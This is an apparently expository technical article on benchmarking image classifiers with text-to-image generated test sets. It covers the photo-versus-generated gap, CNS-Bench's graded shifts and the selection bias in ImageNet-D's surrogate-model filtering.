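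Lowering the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, from 7.5 to 2.5 reduced accuracy from 72.2% to 59.2% with identical prompts. Weaker guidance produces more varied images, which are harder to classify. It also produces less coherent ones, so some of the 13-point drop may come from images that no longer show the object clearly. Accuracy was lowest, at 50.9%, when every image had its own prompt with random additions such as "ugly", "small" or "partially occluded", though these additions are themselves attribute changes.

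The gap also varies between models. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (Bansal and Grover, 2023) compared six classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000-image test set and on the same number of images generated with Stable Diffusion. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Classifier | Photographs | Generated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet | 79.3 | 55.9 | −23.4 |
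| ViT-L, trained on a larger set, then ImageNet | 88.5 | 66.2 | −22.3 |
| MaxViT-XL, trained on a larger set, then ImageNet | 88.3 | 68.6 | −19.7 |
| CLIP, with further training on ImageNet | 81.3 | 64.1 | −17.2 |
| CLIP, without it | 68.3 | 71.9 | +3.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet and generated images | 80.4 | 89.0 | +8.6 |

CLIP is the only model in the table that did better on generated images without having trained on any. Bansal and Grover attribute this to the CLIP encoder inside Stable Diffusion. But the model in the fourth row also started out as CLIP, and further training on ImageNet photographs turned a gain of 3.6 points into a loss of 17.2. The gap therefore seems to depend at least partly on how closely a model is fitted to ImageNet's photographs.

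The gaps for the other models are probably larger than they would be with plain photographic prompts. The prompts came from a list of 80 wordings that includes sketches and other renditions, so part of the loss is due to style. Wrong labels may also contribute. ResNeXt-101's loss shrank from 23.4 to 17.6 points after CLIP filtering removed photographs and generated images that matched their class names poorly. However, this filtering is a biased test for wrong labels because it keeps the images that are easy for CLIP to classify.

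Filtering can even raise accuracy on generated images above accuracy on photographs. ResNet-50 scores 91% on the unaltered images in the finished CNS-Bench test set, which combines learned words with a stricter filter. That is higher than its usual score on ImageNet photographs, although the 100 classes in CNS-Bench may be easier than average.

### Telling generated images from photographs

A network trained for the task can tell generated images from photographs almost perfectly. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a ResNet-50 to separate ImageNet photographs from the output of a diffusion model with an FID of only 2.29, and it was right 99.95% of the time. In a control using two batches from the same generator, it scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

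The network still scored 99.78% when given only the central 16 × 16 pixels of each image, so it did not need the object to be visible. It also did well when the team removed everything except fine detail, but did poorly when only the coarsest light and dark areas remained. The generator evidently gets the broad layout right but leaves traces in the fine detail.

Those generators take a class label as input rather than a written prompt, but the result for text-to-image models was similar. A ResNet-50 identified which of four sources an image came from (real photographs or one of three text-to-image models) with 93% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

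Differences in FID did not match how easily the networks could tell generators' images apart. Two sizes of the same generator had FIDs of 2.91 and 1.81, but the networks distinguished their images with only 57% to 75% accuracy. Two generators with different designs had almost the same FID, and ResNet-50 distinguished their images with 99.7% accuracy. A low FID therefore does not guarantee that a network will respond to generated images as it does to photographs.

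Matching the content more closely does not remove the traces either. In an experiment in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a vision-language model described each of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, and several current generators recreated the photographs from the descriptions. A network could still easily tell the copies from the originals.

An ordinary classifier may still label generated images correctly. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) compares generated images with those in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A network trained to spot generated images succeeded more than 98% of the time, but an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's internal features for the real and generated images overlapped heavily. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored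 up to 96.86% on images from modern generators. However, ten broad classes are an easy test, and fine detail matters more when a classifier has to tell similar dog breeds apart.

### Classifiers trained on newer generators

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap closes as generators improve, using generated images as training data. They used each of 13 open text-to-image models, released between 2022 and 2025, to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 on each model's images, then tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

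| Source of training images | Real photographs | New images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (2024) | 38.9 | 94.6 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The oldest generator produced the best training data. Quality has declined unevenly since then, and Qwen-Image, among the newest, produced the worst. The classifier trained on its images classified Qwen-Image pictures almost perfectly but got fewer than one in ten photographs right.

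The high scores in the last column rule out a failure to learn and suggest that each class looks much the same from one generated image to the next. Adamkiewicz and colleagues checked this with two measures. Density counts how many generated images lie close to real ones, as measured with CLIP's vectors. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby. Many of the generators that made poor training data had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered around a few typical views. Many of the newer models' images show the object clearly in the middle, against a blurred or plain background.

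Texture was a second problem. The team trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep an object's shape but remove its colour and surface, and others on 9 × 9 pixel patches, which show texture but almost no shape. As training data, generated images came much closer to photographs for shape than for texture. Longer prompts, based on descriptions of real photographs, improved variety and shape but barely helped texture.

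Part of the texture problem comes from the compressed grid on which Stable Diffusion and similar models generate images. When the team compressed and rebuilt real photographs in the same way and trained a classifier on them, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but the accuracy of classifiers that used only fine detail fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Compressing and rebuilding the photographs was enough to remove fine detail, even without generating new images. Edited photographs can lose detail in the same way, since many editing tools work on the same kind of grid.

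The generator's age is only part of the explanation. *Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) studied FLUX.2-klein, a generator sped up through distillation, which trains a model to do in a few steps what a slower one does in many. A ResNet-50 trained on its images classified 17.1% of photographs correctly in a 100-class test, compared with 44.7% when trained on images from the slower original, run without extra guidance. Retraining only the fast model's first step to imitate the unguided original raised accuracy to 43.8%, but imitating the original at its default guidance raised it to only 20.1%. Much of the lost variety therefore comes from distillation and strong guidance, which a researcher can often avoid. Richer prompts also narrowed the difference.

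### What this means for test sets

These experiments train classifiers on generated images and test them on photographs, whereas an attribute-controlled test set uses generated images to test models trained on photographs. The results are very different in that direction. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs handle generated images comparatively well, and do increasingly well on images from newer generators. Qwen-Image's 9.9% therefore does not mean that its images are unrecognisable or that a photograph-trained classifier would fail on them.

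The lack of variety matters for testing. If a generator draws every backpack from the front, in good light and in the middle of the frame, a thousand such images barely test whether a model recognises backpacks that are half hidden or seen from above. Such a test set may also understate the effect of the attribute being varied. A classifier that easily recognises a clear, typical backpack may cope with an odd background that would have made it misclassify a blurrier photograph. The poor textures are a separate concern for tests that change an object's material, because those tests depend on the kind of detail that generators reproduce worst.

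Weakening the guidance makes the images more varied, but the object is hard to make out in more of them. A newer generator is more likely to follow a complicated prompt, but its more attractive images don't necessarily make a better test.

### Measuring the drop from a generated base set

The difference between a model's accuracy on photographs and on generated images with a changed attribute has two parts:

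photographs − changed images = (photographs − base images) + (base images − changed images).

The drop in accuracy from photographs to generated images with a changed attribute combines the gap between photographs and generated images with the effect of the attribute. Suppose that moving objects onto grass lowers every model's accuracy by exactly 5 points. With the gaps that Bansal and Grover measured, the drop from photographs would be 28.4 points for ResNeXt-101 and 1.4 points for CLIP. CLIP would look far more robust even though grass affects both models equally. The drop from generated base images would be 5 points for each model.

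The comparison works only if the base and changed images come from the same generator, with the same learned words, guidance, filtering and mix of classes. In ImageNet\*, the filter kept 93% of the base images but only 30% of those meant to show a person next to the object, and almost none for some classes. Vendrow and colleagues therefore included a class only if at least five changed images survived. They averaged accuracy class by class and compared it with accuracy on the base images of the same classes. Otherwise, accuracy could change because the filter had removed the harder classes.

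Matching is still necessary when there is a base set. With the ordinary word "plate", ResNet-50 did badly on Stable Diffusion's images in every setting. Grass would have looked harmless, because the difference between two very low scores would have been small. The 15-point effect only became visible once the base images were good enough for the classifier to get 90% of them right. A base set that is too easy, on the other hand, leaves little room to distinguish between strong models.

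Generated images also give less precise comparisons than paired photographs, because the plate on the grass is not the same plate as in the base image. If the scores of 90% and 75% each came from 50 images, the standard error of the 15-point drop would be about 7 points. Averaging over hundreds of classes reduces this noise, but a result for a single class needs many more images.

The main limitation of a base set is that it only removes the effect of differences from real photographs that the base and changed images share. If adding "in the grass" also makes the generator draw smaller plates or leave off the food, the drop will include the effects of those changes. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data can link an attribute to other features, so a failure may not be due to the attribute alone. A researcher who suspects a particular side effect can check for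 it by generating it without the attribute, as in the plate experiment with empty plates, and then taking a few real photographs of each combination.

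## Changing an attribute by degrees

In most of the tests so far, an attribute is either present or absent, such as the grass under the plate. But snow, fog and rust come in degrees. One model may fail in light snow, while another fails only when snow nearly covers the object. Both would get the same low score on a test set with only heavy snow, and a test set with only light snow would miss the second model's failures.

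Dünkel and colleagues designed CNS-Bench to measure accuracy along such a scale. Each picture comes in six versions, from no change to a strong change, and the object and layout stay as similar as possible.

### A dial for the generator

Written prompts give only rough control over severity. For finer control, the team first tried using the text encoder to encode two descriptions, one with snow and one without, and adding varying amounts of the difference between them. This worked for some classes, but for others it rearranged the scene, produced unrealistic images or failed to increase the snow steadily.

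They changed the generator's weights instead, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on to a trained network. A layer's weights form a large matrix, and the add-on for that layer is the product of two thin ones, so there is much less to learn. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, for example, thin matrices of 1,000 × 4 and 4 × 1,000 hold 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The new weights are

θ\* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

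where θ stands for the original weights, θ_LoRA for the add-on and s for the scale, which sets the severity. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged.

The add-on learns from the generator's own predictions for two descriptions, such as c = "hen" and c₊ = "hen in heavy snow". The training target is

p_θ\*(X | c) ∝ p_θ(X | c) · p_θ(X | c₊)^η,

where p(X | c) is the probability of drawing image X for description c, and η is a fixed weight. With the add-on, the plain prompt should therefore produce pictures that fit both descriptions. Snow looks different on a hen and on a school bus, so the team trained a separate add-on for every class and every kind of change. That made 1,400 add-ons and took about 2,000 GPU hours.

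The add-on stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps. Those steps determine the picture's layout, so an add-on active from the start could change the hen's pose or shape along with the weather. Later steps mostly affect appearance.

CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, or "shifts":

- **Styles:** cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo.
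- **Weather:** heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

The team generated 420,000 images, using 50 starting noises per class and scales of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. A filter removed images that no longer seemed to show the class, and the team kept a series only if all six versions passed. This left 192,168 images, or 32,028 at each scale. Because the same series appear at every scale, a fall in accuracy cannot come from a different mix of objects. However, the set favours objects that remain recognisable under a strong change.

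The team tested more than 40 classifiers, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. When it checked ResNet-50 on snow and cartoon style, the 100 classes were easier than the full 1,000, but average accuracy dropped by similar amounts.

### Gradual and abrupt failures

A failure point is the smallest scale at which a model gets an image wrong:

failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }.

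Here X(s) is the image at scale s, f(X(s)) is the model's answer and c is the correct class. If a model is right at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but wrong at 1.5, its failure point is 1.5, even if it is right again at 2. Because there are only six versions, the true threshold could lie anywhere between 1 and 1.5.

Dünkel and colleagues counted the failure points at each scale. For snow, the count rose gradually with scale. For cartoon style, most failures occurred at a scale of around 1.5. For painting style, failures of DeiT3, a vision transformer, increased gradually, while those of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, rose sharply at 1.5.

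ImageNet's "comic book" class may explain the cartoon result, as the team mentions. A classifier that labels a cartoon hen "comic book" is counted as wrong, though the label describes the picture reasonably well. Snow has no such obvious rival class. "Comic book" is not one of the 100 classes in CNS-Bench, so a tester could remove it from the permitted answers and see how much of the jump remains. Plush toys could cause similar trouble, because ImageNet also has a class for teddy bears.

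### When two models change places

The table shows accuracy in percent from Dünkel and colleagues, averaged over all 14 shifts. DeiT-B, DeiT3-B and ConvNeXt-B were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The CLIP model is similar to DeiT-B in size and design.

| Model | s = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 90 | 90 | 89 | 87 | 83 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP | 87 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 86 |
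| DeiT3-B | 91 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 | 87 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 | 89 |

DeiT-B starts 3 points ahead of CLIP. They are level at a change strength of 1.5, and CLIP leads by 5 points at 2.5. Their averages are the same, so a single overall score would hide this reversal. A test with only mild or only strong changes would favour the model that leads in that range.

The evidence for CLIP's smaller drop is stronger than the evidence for its lead. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, DeiT-B scores 81.8% and CLIP 67.7%, a gap of 14 points rather than the 3 at the start of the scale. CLIP loses about 8 points less than DeiT-B between the two ends of the scale, which is enough to close a 3-point gap but not a 14-point one. The images were also filtered partly with CLIP, which may have raised its score.

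The basic vision transformer, ViT, also changed rank under painting style, losing less accuracy than the other architectures when the change was mild and more when it was strong. For cartoon style, the order stayed the same at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues treated two models as tied if their one-sigma confidence intervals overlapped. This is a fairly lenient standard for calling two models different, so some of the smaller changes in rank could be due to chance.

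### Architecture, size and pre-training

To summarise the drops in one number, the team used the relative corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. For each shift,

relative corruption error = Σₛ (Eₛ − E₀) / Σₛ (Aₛ − A₀),

where Eₛ is the model's error rate at scale s and Aₛ is that of AlexNet. The final figure is the average over the 14 shifts. A value of 0.6 means that the model loses about 60% as much accuracy as AlexNet does, so lower is better.

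| Architecture | Error | Size of DeiT3 | Error | Pre-training of ViT-B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 0.574 | Small | 0.747 | DINOv1 | 0.636 |
| DeiT3 | 0.610 | Medium | 0.758 | MoCo v3 | 0.669 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.686 | Base | 0.610 | Labels, larger dataset | 0.722 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | Large | 0.574 | MAE | 0.732 |
| ViT | 0.926 | Huge | 0.582 | Labels, ImageNet only | 0.926 |

VMamba is a state-space model, which scans the patches of an image in sequence while updating a running summary. The team concludes that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks, but VMamba is the only one in the comparison, and its average accuracy is within about a point of DeiT3-B's at every scale. ViT and DeiT3 have essentially the same architecture and differ mainly in training, yet the gap between them is almost as large as the gap between ViT and VMamba.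 Much of the difference among the five models may therefore come from training rather than architecture.

The metric can also rank a more accurate model lower. ConvNeXt-B matches or beats DeiT3-B at every scale in the accuracy table, yet its relative corruption error is worse because its accuracy starts higher and so can drop further.

Model size had little effect of its own. Larger DeiT3 models mostly had smaller drops in accuracy, but they were also more accurate on ordinary photographs. When the team controlled for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the partial correlation between size and accuracy on the changed images was −0.358 for the DeiT3 family. The extra parameters therefore brought no visible benefit beyond better ordinary accuracy, although the family has only five models.

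For pre-training, the team compared labelled data with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches, while DINOv1 and MoCo v3 learn to produce similar vectors for altered versions of the same photograph. The team then trained all three self-supervised models further on labelled ImageNet photographs. They did much better than the ViT trained only on ImageNet labels, and two of the three also beat the ViT trained on a larger labelled dataset.

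That ViT is a weak baseline, though. DeiT3-B was also trained only on ImageNet labels and scored 0.610, better than any of the self-supervised models. The order among the self-supervised models is also uncertain, because the supplement lists DINOv1's error as 0.676 instead of 0.636, which would put it behind MoCo v3. The supplement also lists DINOv1's accuracy as 84% at both 2 and 2.5, while every other model loses at least 3 points between 2 and 2.5, so one of these values may be a mistake.

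### How severe is a scale of 1.5?

The scale s measures how strongly the add-on acts, not how much the picture changes. In a user study, people could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at a scale of 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. At a scale of 1, no classifier lost more than about 2 points on average, but most of those pictures showed little noticeable change. Raising the scale by 0.5 brought the image closer to the intended shift, as measured by CLIP, only 73% of the time.

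A sudden failure could come from the generator. If a picture still looks like a photograph at strength 1 but is a cartoon at 1.5, every classifier may fail at the same point. *FreeSliders* (2025) measures how evenly the visible change is spread over such a scale, and gives a high score when the picture changes abruptly. Some changes are also easier to make gradually than others. In *FlowSlider* (2026), an image editor with a similar strength setting, turning a shiny compass into a rusty one gives plausible pictures up to a strength of about 4 and severe damage at 10, while turning a rabbit into a cat is already complete at 1.

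Ordinary image corruptions have this problem as well, since the same brightness setting can hide an object in a bright photograph and reveal one in a dark photograph. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measured severity from the picture itself. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives, and defined the visible change as

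v = max(0, 1 − VIF).

They then plotted accuracy against v and took the area under the curve, so that every degree of visible change counts equally. ImageNet-C's five fixed strengths covered only 33% to 59% of the range of v, depending on the corruption. For one kind of noise, ImageNet-C had almost no images with v below 0.5. On ImageNet-C's images with that noise, a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images was more accurate than one also trained on ordinary photographs, but it was less accurate over the full range of v.

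Shen and colleagues also tested 7,718 people, whose accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly past a certain point. That point is a useful reference because a model that fails before people do has a clearer weakness than one that fails at the same point. VIF only suits changes to individual pixels, so it would not work for turning a photo of a hen into a painting. People would probably have to rate the severity of that kind of change.

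Finer steps also don't remove the confounding changes that Dünkel and colleagues warn about. *CompSlider* (2025) shows an example with Concept Sliders, the method CNS-Bench builds on, in which raising a man's age also gave him a hat. If a harmful side effect grows with the scale, accuracy will fall steadily even if the named attribute is harmless. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that snow itself caused the failures.

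### Graded weather on real photographs

Several later tests grade the severity with ordinary image processing instead of a text-to-image model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, at low, middle and high levels of corruptions such as blur and noise. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) increases the intensity of simulated weather or lighting until an object detector fails, then averages the intensity of the first failure over the images. Across seven conditions, Faster R-CNN first failed at 71.9% of the maximum intensity on average, while two versions of YOLO, a faster kind of detector, first failed at about 43%.

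An average like this cannot show the combined effect of fog and darkness. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, tested such combinations on 7,481 driving photographs from the KITTI collection. In their fog, the share of light that gets through from an object d metres away is exp(−0.06 · s · d), where a higher s means thicker fog. At 50 metres, that share is 22% for s = 0.5 and 5% for s = 1.

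The team scored three detectors with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts vehicles found, FP false detections and FN missed vehicles. They required an F1 of at least 0.65. With fog at 0.5 and low light at 1, the order of the detectors reversed completely:

| Detector | Clear photographs | Fog and low light | Settings passed, out of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
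| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s, the best detector in clear weather, was the only one to miss the requirement, but such cases were uncommon. YOLO11s failed and Faster R-CNN passed at only 28 settings, while the reverse happened at 769.

The number of settings to test grows quickly when conditions are combined, since three conditions at nine levels each make 729 settings. The team fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next setting most likely to show which others would pass. On average, about 69 tests were enough to map the boundary between passing and failing with few errors. The same approach could help with generated images, because Dünkel and colleagues found that they could combine snow and cartoon style by adding together the add-ons for each.

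## Keeping only the generated images that fool known models

CNS-Bench keeps both easy and hard images, so its scores indicate how often a classifier fails. ImageNet-D keeps only images that four known models got wrong, so part of its accuracy drop must come from this selection.

### Building ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues built the set in four steps:

1. They took the 113 object classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share and combined each with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The prompts followed fixed patterns, as in "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather". This gives 61,811 combinations.
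2. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated images for every combination. Together these form the image pool, meaning all the images before any selection.
3. Four surrogate models classified the images. A surrogate model is a known model whose mistakes decide which images enter the test set. Here they were three versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, the same model with larger input images, and one based on ResNet-50) and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. The team kept only the shared failures, the images that all four got wrong.
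4. People then checked that the remaining images really showed the named object.

The finished set has 4,835 images: 3,764 with changed backgrounds, 498 with changed textures and 573 with changed materials.

Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of the pool, but their supplement allows a rough bound. They used 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly for a training experiment. Those images and the 4,835 in ImageNet-D put the pool at 115,933 images or more, which is nearly two per combination. ImageNet-D is therefore at most 4.2% of the pool.

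### Accuracy on the selected images

The team then tested target models, which had not been used to choose the images. The table shows some of the models' accuracies in percent, with the drop in percentage points.

| Target model | ImageNet | Backgrounds | Textures | Materials | All of ImageNet-D | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.15 | 7.41 | 10.64 | 12.22 | 8.31 | 48.84 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | 12.38 | 13.65 | 13.44 | 12.64 | 55.02 |
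| ResNet-152 | 69.18 | 13.79 | 13.86 | 18.85 | 14.40 | 54.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14 | 10.49 | 16.87 | 17.63 | 12.00 | 60.14 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67 | 7.68 | 14.06 | 15.53 | 9.27 | 59.40 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 21.47 | 21.29 | 25.83 | 21.96 | 40.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 18.73 | 33.33 | 30.37 | 21.61 | 42.45 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 20.64 | 22.89 | 29.32 | 21.90 | 46.05 |

Accuracy fell by 49 to 60 points for all 17 ordinary classifiers in the comparison and by 41 to 46 points for the three CLIP models. It fell by 30 points for LLaVA and 17 points for MiniGPT-4, vision-language models that had to choose between only two names for each object.

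The CLIP models scored about twice as high as the ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-D, but the two groups may have been tested differently. ResNet-18 usually scores about 69% on ImageNet and ResNet-50 about 77%, yet the team reports 57% and 66%. The lower scores would make sense if the team used only photographs of the 113 classes, many of which are household objects that are hard to tell apart. However, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored about the same as it usually does on all 1,000 classes. Perhaps CLIP chose from 113 names and the other classifiers from 1,000, but the team does not state which list each model used. A shorter list would give CLIP an advantage on ImageNet-D too.

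### Accuracy before selection

On the unselected pool, CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.79% of the images with changed backgrounds, 94.02% of those with changed textures and 93.75% of those with changed materials. It scored 74.64% on ImageNet photographs and 66.91% on ObjectNet. Different lists of permitted answers could explain part of the gap between the pool and ImageNet. The typical, centred objects that text-to-image models draw may also be easier for CLIP to classify.

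These figures give an upper bound on the average effect of each attribute. Because no model can score above 100% on a base set of plain generated objects, changing the background can have lowered ViT-L/14's score by at most 4.2 points on average, changing the texture by at most 6.0 and changing the material by at most 6.3. The true effects are probably smaller, because the model presumably makes some mistakes on plain objects, and some images in the pool do not show the object at all.

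On ImageNet-D itself, ViT-L/14 scores zero by construction, because every image in the set is one that it got wrong. Its drop from photographs to selected images with changed backgrounds splits into two parts:

- From photographs to the whole pool: 74.64 − 95.79 = **−21.15 points**, a gain.
- From the whole pool to the selected images: 95.79 − 0 = **95.79 points**.

The total is 74.64 points, so selection accounts for more than the entire drop. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the whole pool only for ViT-L/14, so we can't calculate how much ResNet-101 or CLIP ViT-B/16 lost through selection. They also report no results for a base set made from plain prompts such as "a backpack".

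Selection can change which attribute looks most harmful. All 17 ordinary classifiers scored lowest on the images with changed backgrounds, but ViT-L/14 made its fewest mistakes on backgrounds in the pool. About 8 images survived selection for each background, 11 for each texture and 18 for each material. If the team generated the same number of images for every combination, a material change was more than twice as likely as a background change to produce an image that survived. Materials therefore seem to cause failures more often, although the failures that backgrounds cause are harder for other models.

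### Selecting photographs in the same way

Zhang and colleagues also ran a control that changes no attributes. They kept only the ImageNet photographs that the surrogate models got wrong and called this set ImageNet (Failure). CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 67.95% on ImageNet, 21.9% on ImageNet-D and 11.09% on ImageNet (Failure). Selection alone therefore lowered CLIP's accuracy by 56.9 points, more than the 46.1-point drop on ImageNet-D. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also did worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D.

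The team presents this as good news because failures on generated images carry over to new models about as well as failures on photographs do. That is fair, but a drop of 40 to 60 points is no evidence that backgrounds, textures or materials caused it, because a set of unaltered photographs chosen in the same way produces a drop of the same size.

Different models tend to fail on the same photographs, which explains why the selected ones are hard for a new model too. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared eleven very different models, including CLIP, a vision transformer and a network trained on stylised images. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. The team also trained 13 variants of ResNet-18, with an average accuracy of 69%. If their mistakes had been independent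 and all photographs equally difficult, the chance of all 13 getting a photograph wrong would have been

0.31¹³ ≈ 0.0000002,

so there would probably have been no such photographs among the 50,000. In fact there were about 7,000.

Some of these photographs are hard because their labels are poor. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five experts reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by a model that scores 89.5% on ImageNet. In 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was acceptable or unclear, or the label was wrong. In 78.3% of the 378 real mistakes, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. Only 13.8% involved a spurious correlation. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) automatically sorts errors into similar groups, including overlapping classes and missing labels, and accounts for up to 95% of the best models' top-1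 errors.

This makes ImageNet (Failure) an imperfect control, because people checked ImageNet-D, while Zhang and colleagues mention no such check for the photographs. If 44% of the selected photographs had a faulty or incomplete label and ViT-B/16 matched none of those labels, its accuracy on the rest would be 11.09 / 0.56, or about 20%, close to its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. The real share of bad labels could be quite different, since weaker models make more genuine mistakes. Meding and colleagues found that label errors, as identified by a software tool, accounted for only a small part of the photographs that every model missed. So the selected photographs may not be harder than ImageNet-D, but even a generous correction for bad labels leaves a very large drop in accuracy without any change of attribute.

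The attributes may still cause errors in some images. ViT-L/14 called a plunger on a badminton court a tennis racket, and the court is an obvious explanation. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to some of their generated images, the results often shared the background or showed an object that belongs with that background. But ViT-L/14 also called a freckled spatula a measuring cup and a painted ladle a mixing bowl. Those could be ordinary confusions between kitchen utensils that might also have happened with a plain spatula or ladle.

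A fairer comparison would apply the same selection to a pool of plain objects and count the shared failures in both pools. If 1% of the plain images and 4% of the images with changed backgrounds were shared failures, the backgrounds would account for about three-quarters of the failures in the second pool, assuming wrong labels were equally common in both.

### From one surrogate to eight

To see how the number of surrogates affects accuracy, Zhang and colleagues made test sets from the failures of one to eight models and measured the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on each set. The extra candidates were two more CLIP models, a vision transformer and VGG16, an older convolutional network. Accuracy fell as the number of surrogates rose, but more slowly after the fourth, and the finished set uses four. The pattern was similar for backgrounds, textures and materials.

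Adding a surrogate only removes the images that surrogate gets right, so the same backgrounds can produce a moderate or a very large drop in accuracy, depending on how many surrogates the researcher uses.

Each extra surrogate also raises the share of out-of-class images, which do not show the object named by their label. Suppose 1,000 images in a pool of 100,000 are out of class, and every surrogate's predictions for them disagree with their labels. If all the surrogates fail on the same 4,000 images, including these 1,000, the out-of-class share rises from 1% in the pool to 25% among the selected images. Human checks can remove out-of-class images from the finished set. But if the team measured the effect of adding surrogates before those checks, as the order of its steps suggests, these images could account for some of the decline.

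### Models that resemble the surrogates

A target model's accuracy on the selected set is

P(target right | all surrogates wrong).

A model identical to one of the surrogates scores zero on the kept images, while a model whose mistakes were unrelated to the surrogates' would score the same as it does on the whole pool. The score therefore depends on both how many mistakes a model makes and how closely they match the surrogates'.

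Suppose two models each misclassify 5,000 of the 100,000 images in the pool, so both are 95% accurate on it. The selected set contains the 4,000 images that all the surrogate models misclassify. If one model gets 3,600 of these wrong and the other gets 2,000 wrong, their accuracies on the selected set are 10% and 50%.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from tests of language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of questions about short texts, using each of 18 language models in turn. For each filter model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal features, removed the questions that these classifiers mostly got right, and repeated the process. They then trained all 18 models on the full task and ranked them on the remaining questions.

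Stronger filter models generally made the questions harder for all the tested models, but most of all for the model used as the filter. Except for the weakest models, which could not rank any lower, models typically dropped several places in the ranking when they were their own filter, and none rose. These drops occurred even though the team had trained the filter and the tested version separately from the same starting model.

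Filtering also favoured questions with doubtful answers. In two of the sets, five people had labelled each question, and they agreed least on the questions that survived a strong filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several different models might be less unfair to any one of them, but expect that it would not solve the problem of doubtful answers. ImageNet-D uses four surrogate models, but three are versions of CLIP.

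### Was the ResNet-50 a surrogate?

A table in Zhang and colleagues' paper can be used to look for the same effect in ImageNet-D. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with four others trained on altered images, a technique called data augmentation. The ImageNet-C column shows mean corruption error, where lower is better.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
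| Ordinary training | 65.82 | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| Stylised images | 63.42 | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix | 66.88 | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| ANT | 65.95 | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| DeepAugment | 66.54 | 70.31 | 9.37 |

The first row is puzzling because an ordinary ResNet-50 was one of the surrogates, and the same network tested in the same way would score 0%. The surrogate and the network in the table must have differed in their weights, their permitted answers or how the software prepared the images. Zhang and colleagues state only that they used publicly available weights. More than one set exists for ResNet-50, so the two may have come from different training runs.

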